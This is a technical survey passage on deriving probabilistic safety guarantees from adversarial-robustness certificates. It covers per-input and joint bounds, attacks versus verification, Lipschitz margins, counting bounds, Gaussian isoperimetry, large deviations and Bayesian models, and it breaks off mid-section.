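# Safety guarantees for probabilistic systems from bounds on adversarial robustness

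## What a robustness bound says and what a safety guarantee says

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that a small malicious change to an input can make a trained classifier misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. These images look unchanged to a person, but the network misclassifies them. Such changes take little computation to find, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes, but random noise rarely produces one unless the noise is large. A system can therefore work well for months with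 ordinary users and then fail the first time someone looks for a weakness.

A failure is any output that the safety specification forbids, such as a speed-limit label for a stop sign or a recipe for a poison. The allowed inputs, which security researchers call the threat model, are those we assume the adversary can use. For images, these are usually all pictures within a stated distance of some original. A robustness bound is a claim that no allowed input causes a failure, or that none raises the chance of failure above a stated level. A certificate is a proof of such a claim.

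A safety guarantee puts a ceiling on the probability of harm, and a probability means nothing until one knows what is random. Four things can be:

- The input, as when a camera adds sensor noise to each frame.
- The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Training starts from a random seed, and a Bayesian model keeps a whole probability distribution over parameters instead of settling on one set.
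- The output. A language model draws each word from a list of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday.
- The environment, as when a robot's wheels slip on a wet floor.

"One failure in a million" could mean, for example, that one user in a million gets a bad answer from a fixed model, or that one training run in a million yields a model that is bad for everybody.

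### Average, per-input and joint bounds

Let A be the set of allowed inputs, and let w be one random draw of the model's parameters, its output sampling, or both. Let p(x) be the probability, over draws of w, that the model fails on input x. Three different upper bounds are then possible.

- **Average bound:** the mean of p(x), for x drawn from a stated distribution D, is at most a.
- **Per-input bound:** p(x) ≤ b for every x in A, each input taken singly.
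- **Joint bound:** Pr[there is some x in A on which draw w fails] ≤ c.

If D only produces inputs from A, and produces them independently of w, the three quantities come in a fixed order:

average failure probability ≤ worst per-input failure probability ≤ joint failure probability.

A mean can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, which gives the left inequality. The right one holds because, for any single allowed input x, a draw that fails on x fails on some allowed input, so failure on some allowed input is at least as likely as failure on x.

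The gaps between them can be large. Suppose there are three equally likely models and three allowed inputs, and each model fails on exactly one input, a different one for each model. The per-input failure probability is 1/3, because only one of the three models fails on any given input. The joint failure probability is 1, because every model fails on some input. If we add 97 inputs on which no model fails, and users pick among the hundred at random, the average failure probability drops to 1/100, while the per-input and joint probabilities stay at 1/3 and 1.

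The relevant bound depends on what the adversary knows and when. In the example, an attacker who must choose an input before the model is drawn succeeds at most one time in three. If the developer draws a model once and publishes its parameters, an attacker can search that model for its bad input, and in the example always finds it. Only a joint bound covers this attacker. An average bound covers users who aren't trying to break the model, provided their inputs follow the distribution D.

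Adding up the per-input failure probabilities gives a bound on the joint failure probability. With n allowed inputs, the joint probability is at most n times the worst per-input one. In the example this gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is exactly right. Real inputs, however, have far too many allowed variations for this bound to be useful. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 brightness values, and if an adversary may shift each by up to two levels, there are up to 5 to the power 3,072 allowed pictures. Multiplying by a number that large gives a vacuous bound, far above the 1 that no probability can exceed.

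For a deterministic model, every p(x) is 0 or 1, and the per-input and joint figures are equal. If a certificate shows that no allowed input causes failure, all three quantities are zero, but this guarantee covers only inputs in A. In use, the probability of failure is at most the joint bound plus the probability that an input falls outside A, and the robustness proof does not limit the second term.

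### Attacks and certificates

Attacking a system tests its robustness with relatively little compute. A typical attack starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly nudges the pixels in whichever direction most increases the network's error, without leaving the allowed set. Any failing input it finds proves that the system is not robust on that set, and anyone can check it. An attack that finds no failure shows only that this search, with this starting point and this many steps, found none. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that attacks are heuristics and can miss adversarial inputs that exist. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it stops the known attacks, and then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

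Certificates therefore give a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) gives the inequality as certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack. Each term is a share of test images. Certified robust accuracy counts the images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change, and accuracy under attack counts those on which no attack succeeded.

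The gap between the robustness measured by attacks and the robustness a verifier can prove can be very wide. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. When each brightness value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, the network withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.26% of test images. A verifier given up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the figures were 41.62% and zero.

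The network may still be robust on the inputs for which the verifier found no proof. Exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as networks grow, and the verifier may have run out of time. The network's true robustness is therefore unknown. In a safety guarantee, the unproved inputs must still count as failures, because only the proved figure can go into the calculation.

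A certificate in the usual sense shows only that a prediction is stable. If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate shows that it gives the same wrong label to nearby images. Certified accuracy addresses this by counting only test images that the classifier labels correctly, but in deployment there are no true labels to check the predictions against.

### Dividing the margin by L

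The simplest certificate needs one inequality. Suppose a system computes a safety score s(x) and fails exactly when the score drops below zero. Suppose also that s is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance the input moves. If the score at x is m, then the score at any input x′ a distance d away is at least m − L·d, which is still zero or more as long as d ≤ m/L. No failure therefore lies within the certified radius m/L of x. With m = 6 and L = 2, an adversary has to move the input by more than 3 units to cause a failure.

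For a classifier with many classes, the margin between the top score and the runner-up replaces m. With Euclidean distance, the radius is the margin divided by √2·L, because the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. One run of the network gives the margin, so once L is known, the certificate takes very little computation.

A large margin proves nothing about robustness unless L is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing all the scores by a constant shrinks the margin and L by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change.

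L is hard to find. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so people multiply the bounds for the individual layers, and the product can grow quickly. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L ≤ 1,024, even if no real input gets stretched that much. Designers therefore build layers that cannot stretch distances, mostly out of orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect without changing lengths. This rules out some popular components, including attention, the central mechanism of modern language models, which has no finite L in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the architecture built on attention) certified at radii comparable to those of image networks.

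A correct theorem can still yield a false guarantee if the program that implements it is wrong. A common method for estimating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though there were many adversarial examples within the certified radius.

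### How far certified training has come

Most current results come from two lines of work. One builds networks with a known L. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters, where most earlier systems had at most 32 million. The other, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network layer by layer, tracking the lowest and highest value each unit can take. It then trains the network to behave well across that range. De Palma's best networks combine such ranges with attacks during training and also learn to imitate the internal features of a network trained on attacks.

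| Images | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 to each value | 81.59% | 64.43% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 to each value | 55.18% | 35.05% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
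| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

ImageNet is the standard large benchmark, with a thousand classes. At distance 1, the best earlier network of this kind in Hu and colleagues' comparison reached 14.2%, so 22.4% is real progress, though the newer network uses about forty times as many parameters. The distances are tiny. A Euclidean budget of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each brightness value by about two thirds of one level out of 255.

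The published numbers probably overstate how well the methods work, too. Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main interval-based methods under equal conditions. They found that progress at the larger radius had stalled and that the original 2019 method was still among the best there for high ordinary accuracy. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they report results on. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse.

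Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images certified as robust at one perturbation size averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of this share reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao conclude that most published gains in certified robustness are smaller than the variation between seeds.

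That conclusion goes too far. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, without trying to make proofs succeed, and checked 100 images per network. De Palma ran certified training six times and reports 64.43 ± 0.24% at 2/255 and 35.05 ± 0.50% at 8/255. The ± is a 95% interval for the mean, which implies a standard deviation between runs of very roughly a quarter of a point and half a point, respectively. On this evidence, certified training seems to give steadier results than ordinary training. In any case, a certificate applies to one trained network, so anyone who retrains has to certify again.

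Le and Cao also split their test images in half and checked whether the networks with the most certificates on one half had the most on the other. The correlation never fell below 96.6% for digits, but it went as low as 31.1% for Mars frost. Picking the seed that certifies best on one set of images may therefore give very little advantage on the next.

### Bounds from counting

When no proof is available, one can run the system many times and count failures. Suppose 100,000 independent runs produce none. If the true failure probability were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^100,000. This equals 1% when p ≈ 0.000046 and is smaller for any larger p, so at 99% confidence the failure probability is at most about 4.6 in 100,000.

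A 99% confidence level means that if the whole procedure were repeated many times, at least 99% of the resulting bounds would be true. It does not mean that this particular bound has a 99% chance of being true. Calculating that chance would require a prior distribution over p.

Clopper-Pearson intervals extend the calculation to any number of failures. The upper limit is the value of p at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 1% of the time. A single failure in the 100,000 draws raises the limit from 4.6 to about 6.6 in 100,000. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which tests how language-model agents choose their tools, pools five batches of 200 trials into one such interval. With 1,000 trials and no failures, the limit is still about 0.46% at 99% confidence, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 4.6 million draws without a failure.

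The draws must be independent and come from the distribution that the guarantee covers, which rules out test images already used to tune the model. Counting over random inputs gives an average bound over that distribution, but an adversary has no reason to choose inputs from it. Fixing one input and sampling the model's outputs bounds p(x) at that input but not at neighbouring inputs.

Counting can also be combined with proof. One method draws models at random and tries to certify each one over all the allowed inputs. If all of 100,000 independent draws are certified, the joint failure probability is at most 4.6 in 100,000 at 99% confidence. A certifier that sometimes misses a true proof only makes that figure too pessimistic. Bayesian neural networks suit this method because they provide a distribution of models to draw from. Randomised smoothing also combines counting with proof, but it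 adds noise to the input and uses a count of the resulting votes to calculate a certified radius.

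## 1975 to 2019: from the nearest failure to the probability of failure

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly, with a certified radius of r in Euclidean distance, and a camera then adds random noise to the photograph. The certificate guarantees that no failure is closer than r, but the chance of an error depends on how likely the noise is to land on any failure, at any distance. There are three standard ways to get from the distance to the probability, and each requires a different assumption.

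The usual model is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each of the photograph's n brightness values. Here the input is random and the classifier is fixed, so all three results are average bounds, with the noisy copies of one photograph as the distribution. They also assume that the noise never changes the correct label. The running example is a CIFAR-10 photograph with n = 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, noise of σ = 0.1, and a certified radius of r = 0.5.

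### No assumption about where the failures lie

A noisy copy can fail only if the noise moves it further than r, so the failure probability is at most the probability that the noise is longer than r.

This bound is very weak in high dimensions. The squared length of the noise is the sum of the squares of its n coordinates, which average σ² each, so the length is nearly always close to σ√n. In the example, σ√n is 5.54 and the standard deviation of the length is 0.07. Almost every noisy copy therefore lies in a thin shell at about eleven times the certified radius. The bound is less than 10^−2,500 below 1, so it is vacuous.

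Lowering the bound on the failure probability to one in a million would require a certified radius of about 5.9, or keeping r = 0.5 and reducing the noise to σ = 0.0085, about two brightness levels out of 255.

No proof can get a tighter bound from the certificate alone, because a system that fails at every point beyond distance r satisfies the certificate and has exactly this failure probability. A tighter bound requires knowing more about the failures.

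### Failures behind a flat boundary

Now suppose that every failure lies on the far side of a flat boundary at distance r from the photograph. The region on one side of a flat boundary is a half-space. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, however many brightness values there are. So

failure probability ≤ Φ(−r/σ),

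where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) comes out below t. In the example this is Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. The dimension n has dropped out altogether, and a radius of 0.475 is now enough for one in a million.

The same bound holds whenever the failure region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let y be the failure nearest to the photograph, and draw the flat boundary through y perpendicular to the line from the photograph to y. No failure z can lie on the photograph's side of this boundary. If one did, the line from y to z would start by moving closer to the photograph, and since convexity makes every point on that line a failure, some failure would be nearer than y.

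Assuming instead that the safe region is convex does not guarantee a low probability of failure. In a linear classifier with ten classes, each of the nine wrong classes scores higher than the correct one in its own half-space, and the safe region is whatever remains. Adding the nine half-space bounds gives 2.6 in a million, which is still small. But a safe region with a gently curved edge can make failure far more likely. Suppose the region is a ball of radius R, with the photograph at distance 0.5 inside the surface. The noise adds about nσ² = 30.7 to the squared distance from the centre of the ball, so about half of all noisy copies end up outside when R is about 31. When R is 62, around 0.6% do. These radii are 62 and 124 times the distance to the nearest failure, so the edges of the balls look flat close to the photograph.

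For a neural network, then, the half-space bound requires a proof about the overall shape of the failure region, and a certified radius gives no information about that shape.

### Certifying the noisy copies instead

The remaining conversion works for failure regions of any shape, but it needs information about the noisy copies as well as the original. It rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975. By the oldest isoperimetric inequality, the disc has the shortest edge of all plane regions with a given area. A disc therefore gains the least area when thickened slightly all round. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability and discs with half-spaces. Of all regions that the noise hits with a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when one adds every point within a distance ε of it.

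In symbols, let μ be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the failure region. Then

Pr[noisy copy lies within ε of a failure] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, derived the form that matters here. Suppose at least half of the noisy copies lie further than r from every failure. Setting ε = r makes the left side at most ½. Since Φ(0) = ½, the quantity in the brackets on the right can't be above zero, and rearranging gives μ ≤ Φ(−r/σ).

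For the example, this is again 3 in 10 million, but it no longer requires any condition on shape. The ball of radius 31 is not a counterexample, because half of the noisy copies there are already failures, which violates the premise.

The same inequality applies to shares other than one half. If 90% of the noisy copies lie further than 0.5 from any failure, the failure probability is at most about 2 in 10 billion. If only 1% do, the failure probability is still at most 0.4%.

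Seven proofs are enough to check the premise. Each one tries to certify the correct label at radius 0.5 around an independently drawn noisy copy. If at most half of all noisy copies were that far from a failure, all seven attempts would succeed with probability at most 1/128, or 0.8%. Seven successes therefore establish the bound of 3 in 10 million at 99% confidence. Without proofs, establishing the same bound at that confidence would take about 16 million draws with no failures.

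The certificates are hard to get. The best network in Hu and colleagues' results certified 55.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.42, and noisy images are harder even to classify correctly. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified only 77.5% of test images correctly in that noise, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on clean images. Randomised smoothing uses the same geometry in the other direction, going from the probability of failure under noise to a certified distance.

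### How flat are real decision boundaries?

Proving anything about the whole failure region of a large network is infeasible, but one can measure whether networks behave as if their boundaries were flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the size of the smallest change that alters a label with the distance to a label change in a random direction. For a flat boundary in n dimensions, the second distance is roughly √n times the first, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10, because a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to the boundary.

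They also considered an attacker who can only change the input within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. This attacker needs a change about √(n/m) times as large as the minimal one. With 1% of the dimensions, the change is ten times as large, which may still be invisible in a photograph.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same relations hold for curved boundaries, provided that the curvature multiplied by the adversarial distance is below a small constant times m/n. The ball in the running example shows why this limit must shrink as n grows. The noise gets longer and reaches further along the boundary, where even a gentle curve brings the boundary much closer.

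Three years later Ford and colleagues ran a direct test. For each test image they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, the standard pixel-nudging attack. Since Φ(−2.33) is 1%, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away if the boundary were flat. On CIFAR-10 they tested a network with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images and one trained on attacked images. On ImageNet they tested only the first two types.

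Most of the results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. Ford and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate in noise with σ = 0.1, which for a linear model puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. Typical noise at that level has length 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than the errors found in random noise. In three dimensions, typical noise would have length 0.17, and an error at distance 0.23 would not be surprising. They conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a network that makes some errors in noise will also have errors close to clean images if its boundary is roughly flat.

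The half-space formula fitted worst for the network trained on attacked images to make it robust. That network's nearest errors were further away than its error rate in noise predicted. It therefore failed in noise more often than the formula, Φ(−r/σ), would suggest, where r is the distance to the nearest error found, and a safety guarantee based on the formula would have been too optimistic.

The problem was extreme in a network for classifying handwritten digits, which had also been trained on attacked images. It had learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which made it resistant to small changes. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which scatters one kind of speck over the image, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network.

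One of the ImageNet pictures also shows how much the measured distance to the nearest error depends on the attack. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labelled a panda a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. An attack that allowed any wrong label found an "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. If the indri region were a half-space at that distance, 38% of the noisy copies would land in it.

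Ford and colleagues then tested the isoperimetric inequality. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and took the median distance to the nearest error found. For all five networks, this median was close to the largest value the inequality allows for the observed error rate. The networks could therefore become only slightly more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise. Most of the gain from training on attacked CIFAR-10 images came from making fewer errors in noise.

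Their results also limit what we can conclude about other kinds of disturbance. Training on attacked images cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. None of the three bounds covers the effect of fog on a camera image, which is not Gaussian noise.

### Stable under noise, open to attack

Errors under random noise imply that there are errors close to the original image, but a network that makes few errors under noise can still be easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained small networks to tell pairs of classes apart and used gradients to search for a small adversarial change to each image. Then they tried 2,000 random changes on each image they had managed to attack, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the adversarial change's length.

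On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 90% of test images (the median over pairs of classes). Random changes up to twice as long as the attack's caused even one error in 2,000 tries on only 0.17% of those images. This rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 40.6% at ten times. On ImageNet, the attack worked on 94.2% of images for ResNet50, a standard network, and random changes up to ten times as long caused an error on only 2.5% of those.

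This is consistent with Ford and colleagues. On a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, noise causes failures 1% of the time only when its length reaches about 24 times the distance to the nearest error, and Sutton and colleagues tested only up to ten times. They also proved that for a flat boundary, the chance of finding the failure with random changes of fixed length shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. A test with random noise can therefore miss a failure that an attacker finds in seconds.

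Their figures also show that the half-space formula can give a failure rate far too low when r is the distance found by an attack. If the CIFAR-10 boundaries were flat and lay exactly where the attack crossed them, random changes of up to ten times that distance should have caused errors on about 3 images in 100,000, but they caused errors on 40.6%. Either the attack missed nearer errors or the boundaries curved towards the images, and the data don't show which. In either case, using the attack's distance as r would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than ten thousand. The formula needs both a certified distance and one of the conditions that make it valid.

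*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) studies families of noise with an adjustable bias, ranging from noise that favours no direction to noise concentrated along the adversarial direction. Rossolini also proposes an attack that searches for failures under conditions statistically closer to uniform noise. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, only some successful adversarial attacks reflected the risk under random disturbance.

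In the running example, a slight bias can greatly raise the failure probability. Suppose σ stays at 0.1 in 3,071 of the 3,072 directions but doubles in the one that leads straight to the flat boundary. The typical length of the noise barely changes, and a person comparing pictures would see no difference, but the failure probability rises from Φ(−5), or 3 in 10 million, to Φ(−2.5), or 0.6%. A guarantee of this kind therefore depends on measuring the noise in the directions where the system is weakest, and an engineer may not know which those are.

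### Limits on how robust a classifier can be

The isoperimetric inequality also implies a limit on robustness. Any classifier that errs on a share μ of Gaussian inputs has an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of at least half of them. Ford and colleagues calculated that at σ = 0.6, pushing that distance beyond 5 would require an error rate below 10^−15, which no feasible number of test images could confirm.

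Earlier papers had proved similar limits for points on a high-dimensional sphere, for Gaussian inputs and for random strings of bits. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the argument to every distribution that has one property, called concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if, for every region that holds at least half of the probability, most of the remaining inputs are close to that region.

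Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of inputs from such a distribution. Expanding the error region by a modest distance makes it cover half of the probability. Otherwise, the uncovered inputs would form a large region, and the original errors would be a non-negligible set far from it, which such a distribution doesn't allow. Expanding the error region by another modest distance makes it cover nearly everything, so an adversary can turn almost any input into an error with a modest change.

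For inputs made of n independent parts, the number of parts the adversary has to alter grows only like √n. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings of 10,000 random bits, the standard concentration bounds imply that an adversary can make it wrong on at least 99% of them by flipping at most 304 bits in each, about 3% of the string.

Photographs are nothing like random bits, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated. Their theorem therefore does not show that robust image classifiers are impossible. It also assumes that the classifier makes some errors, so it does not apply to a classifier that makes none. The theorem is useful for guarantees because it implies that, on a concentrated distribution, a proof that most inputs are far from any failure also proves that failures are rare.

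### The cheapest way to fail

Large deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how quickly rare events become rarer, carries the half-space argument over to other kinds of randomness. The random quantity ξ might be sensor noise, the load on a bridge or a sequence of disturbances to a robot. The theory gives every outcome a cost I(ξ), which is zero at the average outcome and increases as outcomes become less plausible. Its general formula is

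I(ξ) = the maximum over η of { η·ξ − log E[exp(η·ξ′)] },

where η is a vector of the same dimension as ξ and E is the average over random draws ξ′. For Gaussian noise this works out as the squared distance from the average divided by 2σ².

The central approximation is that the failure probability is roughly exp(−I\*), where I\* is the lowest value of the rate function among outcomes that make the system fail. When a rare failure happens, it is nearly always close to an outcome with this lowest value. In the photograph example, I\* is 0.5²/(2 × 0.1²) = 12.5, and exp(−12.5) is about 4 in a million. The half-space formula gave 3 in 10 million, thirteen times less. "Roughly" here means that the ratio of the two sides' logarithms approaches 1 as failures become rarer, so a constant factor like this one can persist.

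*Optimization under rare chance constraints* (Tong, Subramanyam and Rao, 2020) gives conditions for the approximation to hold. The main one is that the failure point where the rate function reaches its minimum, I\*, must be a dominating point, meaning that the whole failure region lies beyond the flat surface that touches its boundary there. For Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, this is the half-space condition again. The condition holds whenever the failure region is convex. When it holds, exp(−I\*) is also an upper bound on the failure probability at any level of rarity, by Chernoff's inequality. Without it, the estimate can be worthless. For the ball of radius 31, I\* is still 12.5, but about half of the noisy copies fail.

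Finding the most likely failure is a search problem that need not get harder as failure becomes rarer. With sampling, the number of draws grows in proportion to the rarity, as Tong and colleagues point out. An adversary faces the same search problem, so attack methods can be used to solve it. However, a search that misses the most likely failure overstates I\* and therefore understates the probability of failure. A guarantee needs a proof that I\* is at least some stated value, which is a robustness certificate that bounds I\* instead of the distance to the nearest failure.

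Structural engineers have worked with this idea for decades. They call the nearest failure under Gaussian uncertainty the most probable point. Their first-order reliability method replaces the failure boundary with a flat one through that point and applies Φ. Maghazeh, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Based Topology Optimization Using Large Deviation Theory*, give an example of the error the flat approximation can cause. They optimised the layout of a beam with random load and material properties, allowing it to deform too much under the load at most 1% of the time. A design that relied on the flat approximation failed in 4% of 10,000 simulated cases.

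Their own method used large-deviation estimates to steer the search for a design, and the resulting beam failed in 0.9% of cases and used about a third more material. Their program regularly corrected the failure probability with a separate sampling method, so this result isn't clean evidence for the large-deviation estimate. Two further designs narrowly exceeded their limits, failing in 0.12% of cases against a limit of 0.1% and in 1.2% against a limit of 1%.

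### Random failures fall faster than the adversary's task grows

Many safety arguments rely on redundancy, where several things have to go wrong together. Suppose a system has N components that each fail 10% of the time, independently, and the whole system fails when at least half of them do. Large deviation theory bounds the probability of system failure by exp(−0.51N). With 20 components the bound is about 4 in 100,000, and with 40 it is about 1 in a billion.

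An adversary who can break components one at a time has to break 10 in a system of 20, or 20 in a system of 40. Doubling the system made random failure about 27,000 times rarer but only doubled the adversary's work. The random failure rate falls exponentially with N, while the work needed to force a failure grows in proportion to N, so a system with a very small failure probability can still have only modest protection against an adversary. With Gaussian noise on a single input, protection measured as distance grows even more slowly, because the work increases with the square of the distance. Doubling the work moves the nearest failure only 41% further away.

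The exponential fall also depends on the components failing independently. If a shared fault disables all of them at once in 1 of every 1,000 uses, the system fails at least that often, whether it has 20 components or 20,000. An adversary who finds the shared fault also needs only one move to make the system fail. Copies of one trained model are therefore poor redundant checks, because they all make the same mistake on the same input.

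Van Parys (2026), in *A stochastic subgradient method with optimal failure exponent*, proves an exact version of the contrast for an algorithm that minimizes a function. The algorithm takes N noisy readings of the slope and fails if the function's value at its final answer is above the minimum by ε or more. Let s be the noise level and R the largest possible distance between the starting point and the minimum. The best achievable worst-case failure probability is about exp(−ε²N/(2R²s²)), and the paper gives a schedule of step sizes that attains it. The proof that no algorithm can do better uses noise that cancels the slope at every reading, so the readings give no information about the function. Cancelling the slope requires a squared disturbance of ε²/R² per reading, or Nε²/R² in total.

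A second result holds N fixed and lets the noise shrink. Let Λ be the size of the smallest sequence of disturbances that makes a deterministic algorithm fail, measured as the square root of the summed squares. As s goes to zero, the ratio of the logarithm of the worst-case failure probability to −Λ²/(2s²) approaches 1. Thus Λ, a purely adversarial quantity, determines how fast random failures disappear.

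The upper bound in this result does not require a dominating point or convexity. Van Parys bounds the probability that the length of the noise exceeds Λ, the same step that gave a vacuous bound for the photograph. It works here because s eventually becomes so small that the typical length of the noise is well below Λ. In high dimensions, s may have to be very small before this happens. For the photograph with r = 0.5, the logarithm of the assumption-free bound comes within 10% of −r²/(2σ²) only once σ has fallen to about 0.0013, a third of one brightness level.

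## 2018 to 2023: Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

The results so far assumed a random input and a fixed classifier, whereas in Bayesian models the function is random and the input is not. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is chosen before seeing any data and is a probability distribution over functions. Training turns the prior into a posterior, which favours functions that fit the data. Each function drawn from the posterior is deterministic, so it either fails on at least one allowed input or is safe on all of them. The posterior therefore gives a probability that the function is safe on every allowed input, and one minus that probability is the joint failure probability.

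*Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) uses an example with ten inputs to show how the probability of safety at each input differs from the probability of safety at all of them. The model is safe at each input with probability 0.85, independently of the others, so it is safe at all ten with probability 0.85^10, or about 0.197. Without independence, the probability of safety at all ten could be anywhere from zero, if every draw fails at some input, to 0.85, if the same draws fail at every input. Adding up the failure probabilities gives no useful lower bound here, because 10 × 0.15 is more than 1. If the model were safe at each input with probability 0.99, the failure probabilities would add up to 0.10, so it would be safe at all ten with probability at least 0.90.

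A box of allowed inputs contains infinitely many points, so a useful joint bound has to use the fact that a function takes similar values at neighbouring inputs.

### A bound for Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. After training, the mean and variance at every input can be calculated exactly from the data.

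Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability that, somewhere in a box T around a test input, the function falls more than δ below its value at that input. The function might be the score of the correct class. They split the drop into a predictable part, the drop in the posterior mean, and a random fluctuation around it. The Borell-TIS inequality, a consequence of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, then says that the largest fluctuation anywhere in T exceeds its own average by u or more with probability at most exp(−u²/(2ξ)). Here ξ is the largest variance of the drop at any single input. This gives

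Pr[some input in T has a drop above δ] ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ)), with η = δ − M − E,

where M is the largest drop in the mean and E is an upper limit on the average of the largest fluctuation. The bound only applies if η is positive.

The bound depends on the size of T through E, which Cardelli and colleagues calculate with Dudley's entropy integral. Roughly, the integral measures how many small regions it takes to cover T, where the distance between two points is how much the function's values differ between them. It grows with the number m of input values that can change. If the function varies across T as much as the theorem's smoothness constant allows, E is about 8√m times the standard deviation of the difference between opposite corners. For a patch of 25 pixels, δ would have to exceed 40 of those standard deviations for the bound to be informative. For random linear functions, the true average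 is easy to calculate and is about a twentieth of E. The bound is therefore very loose in this case, although Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight.

Their experiments were correspondingly small. They used the fact that certain very wide neural networks behave like Gaussian processes, and trained such a process on 1,000 images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They tested 14 small patches across three images, letting an adversary change each pixel in a patch by at most 0.05 or 0.15 of the brightness range. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound for some patches and hardly changed it for others. The search that sharpens the constants can take time exponential in the number of inputs. For a network of finite width, the analysis is an approximation, and nobody can compute its error.

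### Verifying one draw at a time

Nobody can exactly calculate the posterior over a Bayesian neural network's weights (the parameters that multiply the signals between units), so three approximations are common. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples a list of weight settings and would become exact if it ran forever. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with independent weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network at each use.

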